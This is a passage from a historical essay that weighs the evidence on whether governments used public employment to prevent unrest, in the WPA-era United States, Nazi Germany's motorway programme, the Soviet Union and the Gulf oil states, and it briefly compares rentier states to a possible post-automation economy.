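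Roosevelt compared the dole to a narcotic and said he feared that people living on it would lose their self-respect and their habit of working. A ruler who wanted a docile population would have welcomed a narcotic. Hopkins shared Roosevelt's fear, and liked to say that a dole saved a man's body and destroyed his spirit, while a job with a wage saved both. Roosevelt was asking Congress for money, but Hopkins had held these views for years and had nothing obvious to gain by inventing them.

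Officials worried about unrest, especially in 1933. That summer Hopkins sent the journalist Lorena Hickok around the country to write him confidential reports. From Pennsylvania she warned that it would not take much to make Communists of many of the unemployed. But she was describing the need for relief in general, and people drawn to Communism because their children were hungry might have been satisfied with grocery orders rather than jobs.

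The Civilian Conservation Corps fits the old claim about idle men better than the WPA does. When Roosevelt proposed it in March 1933, he spoke of "the threat that enforced idleness brings to spiritual and moral stability". The Corps mainly took unmarried men aged 18 to 25, housed them in army-run camps, often far from home, and sent most of their pay to their families.

The Corps also helped Roosevelt deal with an actual protest. In 1932 thousands of war veterans had camped in Washington to demand early payment of a bonus, and President Hoover had sent troops to drive them out. When about 3,000 came back in May 1933, Roosevelt offered them places in the Corps, and most accepted. His government later sent other veterans who came to Washington to work camps in the South, including some in the Florida Keys, where a hurricane killed more than 250 of them in 1935. This is the clearest case in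 the New Deal of officials using jobs to remove a group that had caused trouble. It involved a few thousand men, whereas the WPA employed millions of people, including many women who supported families and men whom employers considered too old to hire.

In 1939 Roosevelt did claim a benefit for public order. *Striking at the Roots of Crime* (Johnson, Kantor and Fishback, 2007) quotes a speech in which he said that relief had reduced crime because people no longer needed to steal to eat. He called this "an important by-product" and said that his government had had more in mind than the narrow purpose of preventing crime. He had relied on other arguments in his January 1935 message, which supports this account, although a politician looking back would naturally put it this way.

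### Piven and Cloward on disorder and relief

In *Regulating the Poor* (1971), the sociologists Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward made the best-known argument that American relief was a tool for keeping order. They wrote that governments expand relief when mass unemployment leads to disorder and cut it back once the disorder has passed, even if people still need it. In quiet times, they argued, harsh and stingy relief pushes people into the worst-paid jobs.

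Piven and Cloward also offered an explanation for the switch from direct relief to jobs in 1935. In their view, people behave themselves largely because of the routine, supervision and rewards of work. Direct relief may calm a crowd for a while, but it does not restore that discipline, so a government that has used it to end unrest will soon want people working again. This explanation combines what earlier writers had said about occupation and supervision. Unlike those writers, Piven and Cloward had plenty of records to draw on.

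Their account fits the years before the New Deal well. From 1930, unemployed people held hunger marches, fought evictions and besieged relief offices, and large-scale federal relief followed in 1933. It fits the later years less well. The relief figures in this table come from Wallis and colleagues, and the strike counts come from the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Year | All relief cases (monthly average) | WPA cases (monthly average) | Strikes begun |
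|---|---|---|---|
| 1933 | 5.0 million | – | 1,695 |
| 1934 | 6.6 million | – | 1,856 |
| 1935 | 6.3 million | 1.2 million (August to December) | 2,014 |
| 1936 | 5.8 million | 2.5 million | 2,172 |
| 1937 | 5.2 million | 1.8 million | 4,740 |
| 1938 | 6.0 million | 2.6 million | 2,772 |
| 1939 | 6.3 million | 2.4 million | 2,613 |

In 1937 workers occupied car plants and began more than twice as many strikes as the year before, yet the WPA's rolls fell by 30%. In 1938 strikes dropped sharply and the rolls grew by 46%, because a new recession had put millions out of work. The rolls therefore followed unemployment and moved in the opposite direction to strikes. Piven and Cloward could fairly reply that strikers had jobs and that their theory concerned the unemployed. But a government that used the WPA to calm the country would have taken a risk by shrinking it in the most turbulent year of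 the decade.

Historians raised a broader objection in *Social Welfare or Social Control?* (1983), a collection of essays edited by Walter Trattner. Several argued that relief in earlier periods often grew without disorder, and that Piven and Cloward gave too little weight to charity, religion and reform. Another problem is that unemployment causes both hunger and protest, so relief and protest will tend to rise together even if officials care only about hunger.

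Researchers have tested the theory mostly on the 1960s, when some cities had more rioting than others. In 1979 the political scientist Robert Albritton argued that changes in the law explained the growth of the welfare rolls better than riots did. Two years later the sociologists Larry Isaac and William Kelly found that riots helped predict that growth. No comparable test has settled the question for the 1930s.

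### Where the money went

If officials had been spending to prevent unrest, money should have gone to the places where unrest was most likely. Economic historians have mostly tested instead whether Roosevelt was using the money to buy votes. In 1974 Gavin Wright compared the states and found that electoral politics explained New Deal spending much better than need did. Wallis (1987), in *Employment, Politics, and Economic Recovery in the Great Depression*, used new yearly state employment figures and found that politics still mattered, but so did the needs of the unemployed.

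Later studies used data from counties instead of states. Fishback, Kantor and Wallis (2002), in *Can the New Deal's Three R's Be Rehabilitated?*, examined the main programmes separately in more than 3,000 counties. They found that relief spending matched need more closely than farm aid or loans did, but that spending under every programme was also higher where it could win votes. They counted 31 earlier tests of whether more money went where unemployment was higher. In 24, the relationship was in the expected direction, and in 18 it was statistically significant.

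Wallis and colleagues used the switch from FERA to the WPA as a comparison. Under FERA, federal grants became the legal property of the states, and governors and local officials decided how to distribute them. Under the WPA, Hopkins's staff approved individual projects. If Roosevelt had wanted control in order to buy votes, the distribution of WPA money should have depended more on politics than the distribution of FERA money did.

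WPA spending mostly followed need more closely, and electoral advantage less closely, than FERA spending did. Wallis and colleagues compared 3,061 counties with others in the same state. A county whose unemployment was one standard deviation above the state's average received 0.28 standard deviations more WPA money per head, against 0.23 for FERA money. Counties whose voters had often switched parties received slightly more than others from FERA and slightly less from the WPA. But WPA spending depended less than FERA spending on how far local trade had collapsed after 1929, and both agencies favoured counties that had swung to Roosevelt in 1932. All the factors together explained only about 13% of the variation in WPA spending within states.

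Wallis and colleagues think that Roosevelt limited local manipulation out of self-interest, because a mayor could win votes by giving relief jobs only to his supporters, but the resulting scandal would hurt the president. The WPA therefore had its own investigators, who looked into 17,352 complaints and found that about half were justified. Typical cases involved padded payrolls and false claims for hired equipment.

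These results are consistent with spending meant as relief, with some patronage. They cannot rule out fear of unrest as a motive, because the county comparison has no measure of protest, and the government could have sent more money to counties with high unemployment either to relieve hardship or to prevent unrest.

### Private jobs and elections

Employers complained that the WPA took their workers. In a 1937 survey, officials in 19 states reported that some WPA workers had refused private jobs. The WPA investigated such complaints and usually found no support for them when it asked for names and dates.

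Neumann and colleagues tested this with monthly figures from 44 cities. They predicted each month's private employment, earnings and relief spending from the previous nine months of all three, after removing differences between cities and nationwide changes. They then estimated the effects of an unexpected rise in WPA spending over the following three years. In Cleveland, such a rise would have created about 35,200 extra months of WPA work and removed about 23,500 months of private work, or two-thirds of a private job for each relief job. The estimated loss per relief job was 0.92 private jobs in New York and 1.33 in Los Angeles. Private earnings rose a little, which suggests that firms had to pay more.

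If these estimates are right, the WPA in its later years added few jobs overall, but the estimates are shaky. A standard test of whether past WPA spending helps predict private employment found no significant link (p = 0.54), and the sample left out small towns and the whole South. Before mid-1935, when unemployment was higher, relief spending instead added one month of private work for roughly every eight months of relief. A relief job is less likely to take a worker from a private firm when that firm isn't hiring.

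In the same data, WPA spending was higher in election years and rose between August and November, even after allowing for local employment. This suggests patronage, but the analysis covers only 1936 to 1939, a period with two federal elections, one of them in the recession year of 1938. A national decision to fight the recession would look much the same in these figures as a decision to win the election.

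### Crime

Roosevelt's claim about crime has some support. Johnson and colleagues followed 81 large cities from 1930 to 1940 and found that 10% more relief spending was associated with about 1.5% less property crime. They controlled for lasting differences between cities, nationwide changes, police spending and the end of Prohibition, among other things. Cities in deeper trouble got more relief and probably also had more theft, so a simple comparison of cities would tend to hide any benefit.

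*Striking at the Roots of Crime* also compared work relief with direct relief, which bears on Pliny's idea that a man at work has no time to make trouble. An early abstract stated that work relief "was more effective" because it left people less free time. In the 2010 journal version, this became "may have been more effective".

After 1935, direct relief went largely to people whom officials considered unable to work, such as the old, the blind and mothers with small children, while work relief went to people fit for labour. A dollar of work relief could therefore have prevented more crime than a dollar of direct relief simply because it reached people more likely to commit crimes. To isolate the effect of the work, we would need to compare similar people who got the same money with and without a job. Even a clear result would be about theft and would tell us little about riots or rebellion.

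### Strikes by relief workers

Putting unemployed people to work also gave them an employer to strike against. The Workers Alliance, founded in 1935, acted as a union for people on relief and organised marches and sit-ins against cuts in WPA jobs. Its members also protested over direct relief. When New Jersey ran out of relief money in April 1936, they occupied the state assembly chamber for more than a week and held mock debates from the legislators' seats.

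The largest strike came in July 1939. Until then, the WPA had paid skilled building workers union hourly rates, so they could earn their monthly wage in a couple of weeks and then look for other work. Congress now required everyone to work 130 hours a month for the same monthly wage, which cut skilled workers' hourly pay by half or more. Over 100,000 people walked out. At least two people died in clashes in Minneapolis, and federal prosecutors charged more than a hundred people. Roosevelt told the strikers, "You cannot strike against the Government", and the WPA dismissed those who stayed away for more than a few days.

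The strike resembled the June Days in Paris in that a change of terms angered people whom the government had already brought together. But most WPA workers stayed at their jobs, and those who struck wanted their old pay back. Few wanted to overthrow the government.

### Hitler's motorways

Germany's motorways increased support for Hitler, according to *Highway to Hitler* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2026), but the jobs seem to have had little to do with it. The Nazi government began building the motorways in September 1933 and made them a centrepiece of its propaganda about defeating unemployment. They are still often cited as proof that a dictator can win loyalty with jobs.

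Planners had hoped to employ up to 600,000 people on Germany's motorways, but the workforce was 59,000 in August 1934 and peaked at 121,000 in June 1936. Between January 1933 and the summer of 1934, German unemployment fell from six million to 2.5 million. Even if all 59,000 motorway workers had previously been unemployed, hiring them would account for less than 2% of that fall.

Voigtländer and Voth compared two votes in more than 3,000 towns. In November 1933, when only about 3,000 men were working on the motorways, Germans could vote for a single list of Nazi candidates or spoil their ballots. In August 1934 they voted on whether Hitler should be both president and chancellor. Support fell slightly nationwide, from about 92% to 90%, but it held up better near the new roads. Towns one kilometre from a motorway gained between 1.1 and 2.8 percentage points relative to towns 100 kilometres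 away, depending on which other differences between towns Voigtländer and Voth took into account.

That is a small shift, but few opponents were left to win over. Roughly 15% of eligible voters had opposed the regime in 1933, if people who stayed at home are counted as opponents. A gain of 2.3 points would therefore mean that about 16% of these opponents had changed their minds (2.3 divided by 15, allowing for rounding). Voigtländer and Voth's estimates of this share range from 6% to 17%, depending on the method.

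Voigtländer and Voth checked whether the Nazis had built roads where they expected to gain support anyway. They worked out the cheapest routes between the cities the network was meant to connect, given the slope of the land and other obstacles. Towns that happened to lie near these routes also swung towards Hitler, even with the cities at either end left out. Before large-scale building began, distance from the future motorways had made no difference in elections.

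Voigtländer and Voth then looked for the reason the motorways won votes. In the 253 cities with suitable figures, unemployment fell no faster near the motorways than elsewhere. Stretches that the government had approved but not begun had about the same effect on votes as those under construction, although they had created no jobs yet. Car ownership made no difference either, and no stretch had opened to traffic. The roads had almost no effect on votes where radio reception was poor, and the effect was about four times as large where it was good. The roads also won more support in states that had had unstable governments before 1933. Voigtländer and Voth conclude that people took the roads as a sign that the government could get things done, and that propaganda encouraged this view.

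Fear is the main rival explanation. Storm troopers stood at the polling stations, and officials could have falsified results. But intimidation or fraud would explain the pattern only if it had increased more near the roads between the two votes, and statistical checks for fraud found no connection with motorway building. It is harder to rule out that a visible, successful project persuaded opponents that the regime would last and that voting against it was dangerous. Voigtländer and Voth think this less likely because the regime later became so popular, but they accept that their data cannot fully separate such fear from genuine support.

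Work and supervision do not seem to have won over the workers who built the motorways. Many were unemployed men from the big cities, who lived in barracks under harsh discipline and earned low wages. Some painted anti-Nazi slogans on the lorries, and some went on strike. Loyalty did increase among people who lived near the motorways and owned a radio.

### Support is not the same as safety from revolt

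A government can win over millions of people who would never have rebelled. Most of the Germans who changed their votes in 1934 lived in places that had supported moderate parties. The motorways made much less difference in areas where the Communists had been strong, which were also where the regime had most reason to expect popular resistance.

The most serious threats to Hitler in the summer of 1934 came from storm trooper leaders and conservatives, not from the unemployed. The storm trooper leaders were talking of a second revolution, and the conservatives hoped that the army would step in. Hitler had leading storm troopers and several conservatives murdered. The August vote still helped him, because the 90% result showed any remaining opponents how alone they were. Popular support can discourage revolt in this way by changing what opponents expect of other people, which doesn't require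 keeping those opponents busy.

The New Deal also seems to have won lasting loyalty. Caprettini and Voth (2023) found in *New Deal, New Patriots* that Americans who had benefited more from its spending bought more war bonds in the Second World War, volunteered more often and won more medals. Volunteering in the First World War had not followed this pattern. To show that the spending caused the patriotism, Caprettini and Voth used droughts and seats on congressional committees, both of which brought some areas more farm aid for reasons unrelated to patriotism. Because much of that aid paid farmers to leave land unplanted, the best evidence that New Deal money made people loyal comes partly from payments for doing less work.

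Nobody has a good way to tell whether the WPA prevented a revolt. The United States had no revolution after 1935, but it had none between 1930 and early 1933 either, when unemployment climbed to a quarter of the workforce and Washington provided almost no relief. There was serious violence in those years. In March 1932, for example, police and company guards killed four people on a hunger march to Ford's River Rouge plant near Detroit. But that November, most of the discontented voted for Roosevelt.

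## Full employment in the Soviet Union

The WPA closed when war production gave Americans other jobs. For about sixty years, the Soviet Union employed nearly everyone who could work, and its factories kept many workers they didn't need. Some Western scholars came to see these surplus jobs as part of a bargain in which the state provided security and workers stayed out of politics. But central planning could also have produced these jobs without anyone intending it.

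### From benefits to a duty to work

In the 1920s the Soviet Union had ordinary unemployment, and the state paid benefits to people out of work. *Labor Force Materials for the Study of Unemployment in the Soviet Union* (Eason, 1957) reports that unemployment rose from 0.2 million people in 1922 to 1.7 million in 1929. The 1929 figure was only 2% of the labour force, because most people worked on family farms, but it was 18% of those who depended on wages.

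The First Five-Year Plan, which began in 1928, started so many factories, dams and mines at once that employers ran short of workers. On 9 October 1930 the government stopped paying unemployment benefits. The People's Commissariat of Labor's *End of Unemployment Benefits* (1930) gives the reason as "the great shortage of labor in all branches of State industry". Labour exchanges had to send the unemployed to work immediately, in their own trade or another, and could accept no excuse except illness. They removed people who refused work for any other reason from the register, which also lowered the official count of unemployed people.

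On 20 October the Communist Party's Central Committee announced that unemployment no longer existed. According to the International Institute of Social History's *Liquidation of Unemployment*, officials then urged workers' widows, teenagers and urban housewives to sign up for jobs. A note to the letters of Stalin (1930) quotes the Committee's complaint that labour officials had kept "hundreds of thousands of 'unemployed' on benefits" instead of finding them work. The recruitment of housewives suggests that the government needed more workers and was not inventing jobs to keep idle men out of trouble.

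Workers' behaviour confirms that the labour shortage was real. Filtzer (1996), in *Labor discipline and the decline of the soviet system*, reports that in 1930–31 the average worker changed jobs every seven or eight months. Stalin's government tried to stop this with increasingly harsh laws, and in 1940 made absence and unauthorised quitting crimes. During the war, the authorities prosecuted about a million workers a year for absence and another 200,000 for quitting. The government repealed the law only in 1956.

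The *1936 Constitution of the USSR* guaranteed every citizen a job and payment for it. Another article made work "a duty and a matter of honor" for everyone able to do it, on the principle that those who did not work should not eat.

From 1957 several of the smaller Soviet republics passed laws against "parasites", and Russia followed in 1961. Russia's *Law Against Parasites* (Supreme Soviet of the RSFSR, 1961) let officials banish offenders for two to five years and make them work. It covered not only the idle but also people who lived on rent or private trade, including those who kept a nominal job as cover. Later rules defined a parasite as someone who had lived on unearned income for more than four months, according to The Moscow Times (2016). Under the 1970s procedure reproduced in *Five Official Documents, ’75-77 (47.17)* (A Chronicle of Current Events, 2021), the police gave people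 a warning and a month to find a job before considering criminal charges.

Joseph Brodsky, a 23-year-old Leningrad poet who later won the Nobel Prize, went on trial for parasitism in February 1964. The journalist Frida Vigdorova took notes in court. The judge asked what he did for a living, and he answered that he wrote poems and translated (A Chronicle of Current Events, *The trial of Joseph Brodsky, 18 February 1964 (excerpt)*). She then asked who had recognised him as a poet (Hoover Institution). The court sentenced him to five years' exile with labour in the far north, but the authorities released him after a year and a half.

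Lopatina (2022), in *Secret Police and Practices of Social Control*, treats Brodsky's case as an example of how the state controlled young people. Brodsky was already working, and nobody expected him to riot. The authorities disliked his poems and his influence, and the duty to work gave them a charge to bring against him. This law made it an offence to have no official workplace, and someone without one had no foreman to report on him. The duty to work therefore helped the state supervise people, whether or not their jobs produced anything.

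### Why managers kept workers they did not need

The Soviet planning system encouraged managers both to have more workers than they needed, as they often did, and to complain constantly of labor shortages.

A manager's bonus and career depended mainly on meeting an output target, but the factories that supplied him often delivered late or sent the wrong thing. A plant might do little for half the month and then make most of its target in a rush at the end, known as "storming", and the manager needed enough workers for the rush.

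Extra workers cost a Soviet manager almost nothing. According to Granick's *Labor Markets in the USSR* (1979), planners set a firm's wage fund, the total it could spend on pay, by multiplying the planned number of employees in each trade and grade by national pay scales, then adding a percentage for bonuses and piece-rate earnings. A manager who convinced planners that he needed more people therefore got the money to pay them.

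If a Soviet firm made a loss, the state usually covered it. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this a soft budget constraint, meaning that a firm can keep spending more than it earns because its managers expect a rescue. A Soviet firm could therefore survive overstaffing that would eventually bankrupt a private firm.

Suppose a plant must make 2,400 parts a month. A worker makes 10 parts in a normal week and 15 in a week of storming. Steel arrives on time in eight months of the year and two weeks late in the other four. The manager gets a 100-rouble bonus for each month he meets the target, and each worker earns 150 roubles a month. All these figures are invented.

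| | 60 workers | 80 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Possible output when steel is on time (four normal weeks) | 2,400 | 3,200 |
| Possible output when steel is late (two weeks of storming) | 1,800 | 2,400 |
| Months in which the plant meets its target | 8 | 12 |
| Manager's bonuses for the year | 800 roubles | 1,200 roubles |
| Wages for the year | 108,000 roubles | 144,000 roubles |

The 20 extra workers bring the manager 400 roubles and cost the state 36,000. The plant could make 3,200 parts in a good month, but the manager has reason to stop near 2,400, because planners who saw the higher figure might raise his target. An owner who paid the wages himself would look for something cheaper than 20 spare workers, such as a reserve of steel.

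Even unfilled posts were useful to managers. Granick notes that a firm could pay its workers extra for covering a vacancy, and that planners still counted the post when they set the wage fund. Managers therefore wanted to list as many posts as possible, which helps explain how a factory could report vacancies while some of its workers stood idle.

But managers could not hire without limit. The authorities enforced the wage fund more strictly than other budgets, and each new worker left less for everyone else's bonuses. Granick reports that in 1973 employers did not hire about 26% of the people whom labour offices sent to fill reported vacancies.

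Filtzer describes how the labor shortage then perpetuated itself. Because jobs were plentiful, workers could ignore orders or leave. Work was therefore slow and often bad, which led to more breakdowns and late deliveries, and managers kept still more people in reserve to cope with them.

### How much labour was surplus

Economists have used the term "hidden unemployment" for workers a firm would not employ if it had to limit its costs. Eason cites two economists who doubted that anyone could measure it accurately, because low output per worker could also result from poor machines or missing materials.

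Idle time gives a rough idea of the scale. Filtzer reports that under Nikita Khrushchev (1953 to 1964), the average industrial worker was idle for 13 to 14% of each shift, or at least 30 working days a year. In the late 1980s the figure was 10 to 20%. At 15%, a factory could in theory have done the same work with 85 of every 100 employees, but workers spent much of their idle time waiting for parts, and the remaining 85 would still have had to wait for them.

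Open unemployment was very low. *Unemployment in the Soviet Union* (Gregory and Collier, 1988) used a survey of 2,793 emigrants to the United States to estimate urban unemployment in the European part of the country in the late 1970s. The rate was low by Western standards and similar for men and women, though educated people were more likely than others to be unemployed. Interviews from the same research project put average unemployment at about 1.2% between 1974 and 1979, counting only spells of a month or more. Emigrants were not typical Soviet citizens, but since they had chosen to leave, they had little reason to flatter the system.

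Low unemployment partly reflected how little choice people had. Granick points out that with no unemployment benefits and with the parasite laws in force, trained people took whatever work was available. In 1975, about a third of industrial technicians, who had qualifications in science or engineering, were doing manual jobs.

### Effort and morale

Workers joked that they pretended to work and their bosses pretended to pay them. Granick takes the joke as a sign of low effort, which he attributes to how planners set pay. If a firm's workers produced more than planned, they earned more that year, but planners took away most of the gain when they set the next year's wage fund. Workers had to improve again to get it back, so they had little reason to work harder permanently.

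Spare time at work was not necessarily restful. Filtzer reports that workers found stopping and starting more tiring than a fast but steady pace. They disliked searching the factory for missing tools and repairing faulty parts, and they had to make up lost time with overtime. At Leningrad's Kirov works, workers in one efficient machine shop could see that the tractor parts they made were going into storage because other shops had fallen behind.

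Workers also shopped at the factory. In 1937 people sold books and ice cream in the corridors of Moscow's Elektrozavod works. In 1991 a superintendent at a fertiliser plant estimated that his workers spent 10 to 15% of their working time collecting meat, jackets and televisions that the plant had obtained by barter. Surplus jobs kept people on the premises, but did not always keep them busy or closely watched.

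### A goal or a by-product

Granick argues that Soviet leaders had three aims after the war: very low unemployment at all times, a worker's right to keep his existing job, and low inflation. In his view, they achieved all three but made large sacrifices to do so, giving up productivity, the right mix of goods in the shops and much of their control over private trade.

His main evidence is an experiment that began in 1967 at a chemical works in Shchekino, south of Moscow. The state promised some firms a fixed wage fund for several years, however many people they employed, so the workers who stayed could share the pay of those who left. Productivity at the original plant grew three times as fast in the first four years as in the next five. Officials praised the scheme constantly, but few firms joined it. Granick argues that this was because, if the scheme had spread, firms would have stopped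 absorbing workers whom nearby firms did not hire, and unemployment would have appeared.

His later book, *Job Rights in the Soviet Union*, contrasts this view with a simpler one, that the economy was overheated and employers wanted every worker they could get. The British economist Philip Hanson made a similar argument in a 1986 essay, describing Soviet full employment in the title as "serendipitous". Against the Current's *Perestroika and the Working Class* also attributes job security mainly to the shortage of labour.

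The by-product explanation fits the origin of the surplus jobs better. Managers were already hoarding workers under Stalin, when the government was prosecuting people for leaving their jobs. A government that did this had probably not designed its wage system to keep workers comfortable. The Shchekino scheme's limited spread could have a similar cause, since ministries under pressure to meet the current year's plan had reason to take back savings they had promised not to touch.

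Granick's argument is more convincing about why the system lasted. The reforms of 1956 made it harder for managers to dismiss people, although the planning system did not require this. Later leaders knew that surplus labour was expensive and still avoided mass dismissals. They may have feared unrest, but full employment was also a central promise of their ideology, and they had taught for decades that unemployment was a disease of capitalism. Their avoidance of mass dismissals therefore does not show that they expected the unemployed to rebel.

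### Security in return for quiet

In *Gorbachev's Social Contract* (1987), the political scientist Peter Hauslohner explained the leaders' caution as part of a tacit social contract. He argued that after Stalin's death the state offered secure jobs, stable prices and fairly equal wages, and in return people accepted its rule.

Linda Cook tested the idea in a 1993 book by examining decisions on job security, shop prices and social services. She looked for times when these policies were costly, because a government that kept them anyway must have had a strong reason. This is a good test of the leaders' side of the bargain. Cook and Dimitrov (2017) returned to the question in *The social contract revisited*, using newly available archives, and concluded that communist and other authoritarian leaders meet people's consumption needs as a strategy for staying in power. They list secure jobs alongside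 housing, services and consumer goods, so even if the bargain was real, the jobs may not have been what kept people quiet.

The workers' side is much harder to test, since people may keep quiet because they are content, frightened or too busy queuing for food. Wegren observes in *The Rise, Fall and Post-Soviet Transformation of the Rural Social Contract* that after the Soviet collapse, support for the countryside fell and living standards there plunged, but rural people stayed as quiet as before. He attributes this to a new social contract. A simpler reading is that the old one had never been the main reason for the quiet. If a social contract can explain quiet under both generous support and neglect, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the theory.

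### Novocherkassk and the price of meat

On 1 June 1962 the Soviet government raised meat prices by about 30% and butter prices by about 25%. Managers at the locomotive works in Novocherkassk, in southern Russia, had recently cut piece rates, so many workers there were already earning less. The workers went on strike and blocked the railway, and the next day thousands marched to the Party's offices in the city centre. Soldiers fired into the crowd and killed about two dozen people. Courts later sentenced seven men to death, and the authorities kept the killings out of the newspapers for a quarter of a century.

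Having jobs did not stop the marchers from protesting when their real income fell. Their workplace also brought them together, as the workshops in Paris had done in 1848. The leaders responded with force, but they also became very cautious about food. After a bad harvest in 1963 they sold gold to buy grain abroad, and they kept the basic state price of meat at its 1962 level until 1991, with the state paying the difference as production costs rose. These measures are better evidence that the leaders feared angry workers than anything in their employment policy, and suggest that they thought cheap food would keep those workers quiet.

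Poland's communist government also provided nearly full employment, but this did not keep workers quiet. Price rises led to strikes and riots in 1970 and 1976, and in 1980 they set off the strikes that produced Solidarity, an independent trade union with millions of members. However, Poles had more ways to organise outside the state than Soviet citizens did, because the Polish church was strong and most farms were private.

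### Why Soviet workers stayed quiet for so long

Most strikes in the Soviet Union between 1962 and the late 1980s were short and confined to one workplace. Workers could not legally form independent unions. When the miner Vladimir Klebanov tried to start one in 1978, the authorities put him in a psychiatric hospital. Milder penalties affected more people. *The Earnings of Soviet Workers* (Gregory and Kohlhase, 1988) found from interviews with emigrants that workers' political behaviour outside the firm affected their pay.

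Lazarev (2003), in *Promotion Contracts and Support for the Soviet Regime*, models the Party's rule as an exchange in which activists gave political support in return for later promotion to privileged posts. This patronage depended on good jobs being scarce. A spare post in a factory was worth much less as a reward, because the worker could easily find another job.

Repression and cheap food therefore explain much of the lack of unrest, and living conditions were also improving. From the mid-1950s the state built flats on an enormous scale, and many families moved out of shared apartments into their own. But jobs also helped prevent unrest. Filtzer describes how factories distributed housing, scarce food, childcare and holidays, which gave managers great power over individual workers and encouraged political passivity. A worker who offended his manager might keep his wage but lose his place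 in the queue for a flat.

Plentiful jobs also gave unhappy workers an alternative to protest. After 1956 about 17% of the workforce changed jobs each year. A worker who hated his foreman could leave on two weeks' notice, which was much safer than organising a strike. Filtzer adds that Stalin's officials had divided factory work into tiny tasks, each with its own piece rate, partly to keep workers from acting together. If he is right, the state did organise work to prevent resistance, but by separating workers rather than by hiring more of them than it needed.

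The quiet among workers ended while almost everyone still had a job. In July 1989 miners in the Siberian town of Mezhdurechensk stopped work, and within two weeks about 400,000 miners were on strike across the country. They wanted soap to wash with after a shift, more food in the shops, better housing and higher pay for night work. Many also wanted their mines to be more independent of the ministries in Moscow. Supplies had been getting worse, and Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader since 1985, had relaxed censorship and police control. His government negotiated with the strikers instead of shooting at them.

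Full employment lasted from the early 1930s to the end of the Soviet Union, so it cannot explain why workers protested in 1962 and 1989 and stayed mostly quiet in between. Changes in prices, supplies and repression fit that timing much better. Secure jobs may still have prevented some unrest throughout the period, but the government never dismissed millions of people, so nobody knows how they would have reacted.

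Steelworkers in the same regions mostly stayed at work in 1989. In *Hot Coal, Cold Steel* (1997), the political scientist Stephen Crowley argued that steel plants provided more housing, food and other goods than mines did, so steelworkers depended more on management and had more to lose by striking. It may also have mattered that miners rely on one another underground, and that a blast furnace is harder to shut down safely than a coal face. Both groups had secure jobs, so job security cannot explain why the miners went on strike and most steelworkers did not.

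## Oil states and China: public jobs for political ends

Soviet planners wanted every worker they could get, but an oil state can fund itself even if most of its citizens do not work. Political scientists call a state a rentier state if it lives mainly on income, such as oil revenue, that requires little labour or tax from its citizens. Rentier states are the closest existing analogue of a post-automation state, in which machines would do most of the economically valuable work and revenue would no longer depend on most people having jobs.

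Kuwait is an extreme example. Figures in the International Monetary Fund's regular review of the country, *Kuwait 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026), imply that oil and the returns on invested oil money brought in about 91% of public revenue in 2025. The state's savings fund held roughly $1 trillion, or more than $600,000 for each citizen. Kuwait's rulers have shared this wealth mostly through government jobs and cheap energy, though they could have shared it mainly by sending people money.

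The comparison with automation is limited because foreigners, not machines, do Kuwait's private work. Foreigners made up 96.4% of the private workforce in mid-2026, according to GPA's *Public-private employment divide persists* (2026), a news item based on official counts. Because they accept low pay, private firms have little reason to hire citizens at wages citizens would accept, and automation might have the same effect. But the government can send foreign workers home in a slump. Noria Research also points out that Gulf citizens owe part of their comfort to this cheap labour, especially in their own homes.

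Kuwait has only about 1.6 million citizens to provide for. Its oil income falls whenever the price does and will eventually run out. The Kuwaiti state owns the oil, whereas private companies own most advanced AI systems, so a government would have to tax those companies before it had any AI income to share.

### A government job as a share of the oil

At the end of June 2026, 397,165 of Kuwait's 495,697 working citizens, or 80.1%, had government jobs. In 2018, 335,000 Kuwaitis worked in the public sector and 64,000 in the private sector, according to *Reforming the Gulf rentier state*, a set of slides by the political scientist Steffen Hertog. By the end of 2025, the numbers were 395,300 and 67,200, the Arab Times (2026) reported. If the two counts are comparable, about 95% of the added jobs were public. Hertog writes in *The case for an Arabian Universal Basic Income* that about two-thirds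 of employed citizens across the Gulf monarchies work for the state.

Government jobs in the Gulf pay better than private ones. Economic Research Forum (2025) cites a gap of 150% to 250% between average public and private wages, but this probably compares citizens in offices with foreign labourers on building sites. Among citizens alone, the gap is smaller. In early 2017, Saudis earned an average of about $2,800 a month in government and $2,000 in private firms, where foreigners earned $1,000. Kuwaitis in private firms earn 26% less than those in government, according to Zawya, and Hertog put the difference at about $1,400 a month. A Kuwaiti economist told Zawya that the government rarely dismisses anyone, "regardless of their productivity".

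Officials create many of these posts to absorb new graduates, whether or not a ministry needs the staff. The posts are therefore at least partly make-work, though the evidence of idleness is mostly anecdotal. In 2016 the Saudi civil service minister said on television that government employees worked barely an hour a day, but he was defending pay cuts. The Economic Research Forum infers from low output per worker that many public jobs in oil states add little. Large numbers of low-paid, low-skilled foreign workers would also reduce output per worker, so low output is weak evidence about office jobs.

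If the minister was even roughly right, Pliny's idea of filling empty days cannot explain these jobs, because an hour a day at a desk leaves plenty of time to cause trouble. The jobs look more like a way to distribute income.

### Saudi Arabia during the Arab uprisings

In early 2011 protesters forced out the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt, and Saudi activists called for a "Day of Rage" on 11 March. King Abdullah announced new benefits on 23 February and a much larger set on 18 March. Together they were worth about $130 billion, roughly a quarter of the previous year's national output. They included half a million homes and, for government employees, two months' extra pay and a minimum wage of 3,000 riyals ($800) a month. The king also promised an unemployment benefit, later set at up to 2,000 riyals a month, and 60,000 new jobs in the Interior Ministry, which ran the police.

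The timing makes fear of unrest the most likely motive, but most of the money did not go to make-work. The unemployment benefit was close to a transfer, although recipients had to look for work. Most recipients turned out to be women, who were less likely than young men to riot. The Interior Ministry posts did create work, but it was useful to the king, since more police could put down an uprising. Police had already filled the streets of Riyadh on 11 March, a week before the larger package, and hardly anyone had marched.

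Other Gulf rulers offered jobs or cash that year. Oman's sultan promised 50,000 jobs as protests spread. Bahrain's king promised every family 1,000 Bahraini dinars (about $2,650) three days before mass protests began there. Kuwait gave each citizen 1,000 Kuwaiti dinars (about $3,600) and more than a year of free basic food, yet in November protesters angry about corruption stormed its parliament. The events of 2011 therefore do not show that Gulf rulers trusted jobs more than cash, or that either reliably prevented unrest.

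The Saudi government later found it hard to take benefits back. In September 2016, after oil prices had fallen, it cancelled many of its employees' bonuses and allowances. The following April, as anonymous campaigners online called for protests, the king restored them and dismissed the civil service minister. Officials said the budget had improved.

### Attempts at reform

Freer (2021) wrote that the IMF's advice on sharing wealth differently had been politically impossible to follow in Kuwait, because citizens had come to expect their share. Kuwait's elected parliament was the strongest in the Gulf and often resisted cuts. In May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years, which removed one obstacle to cuts.

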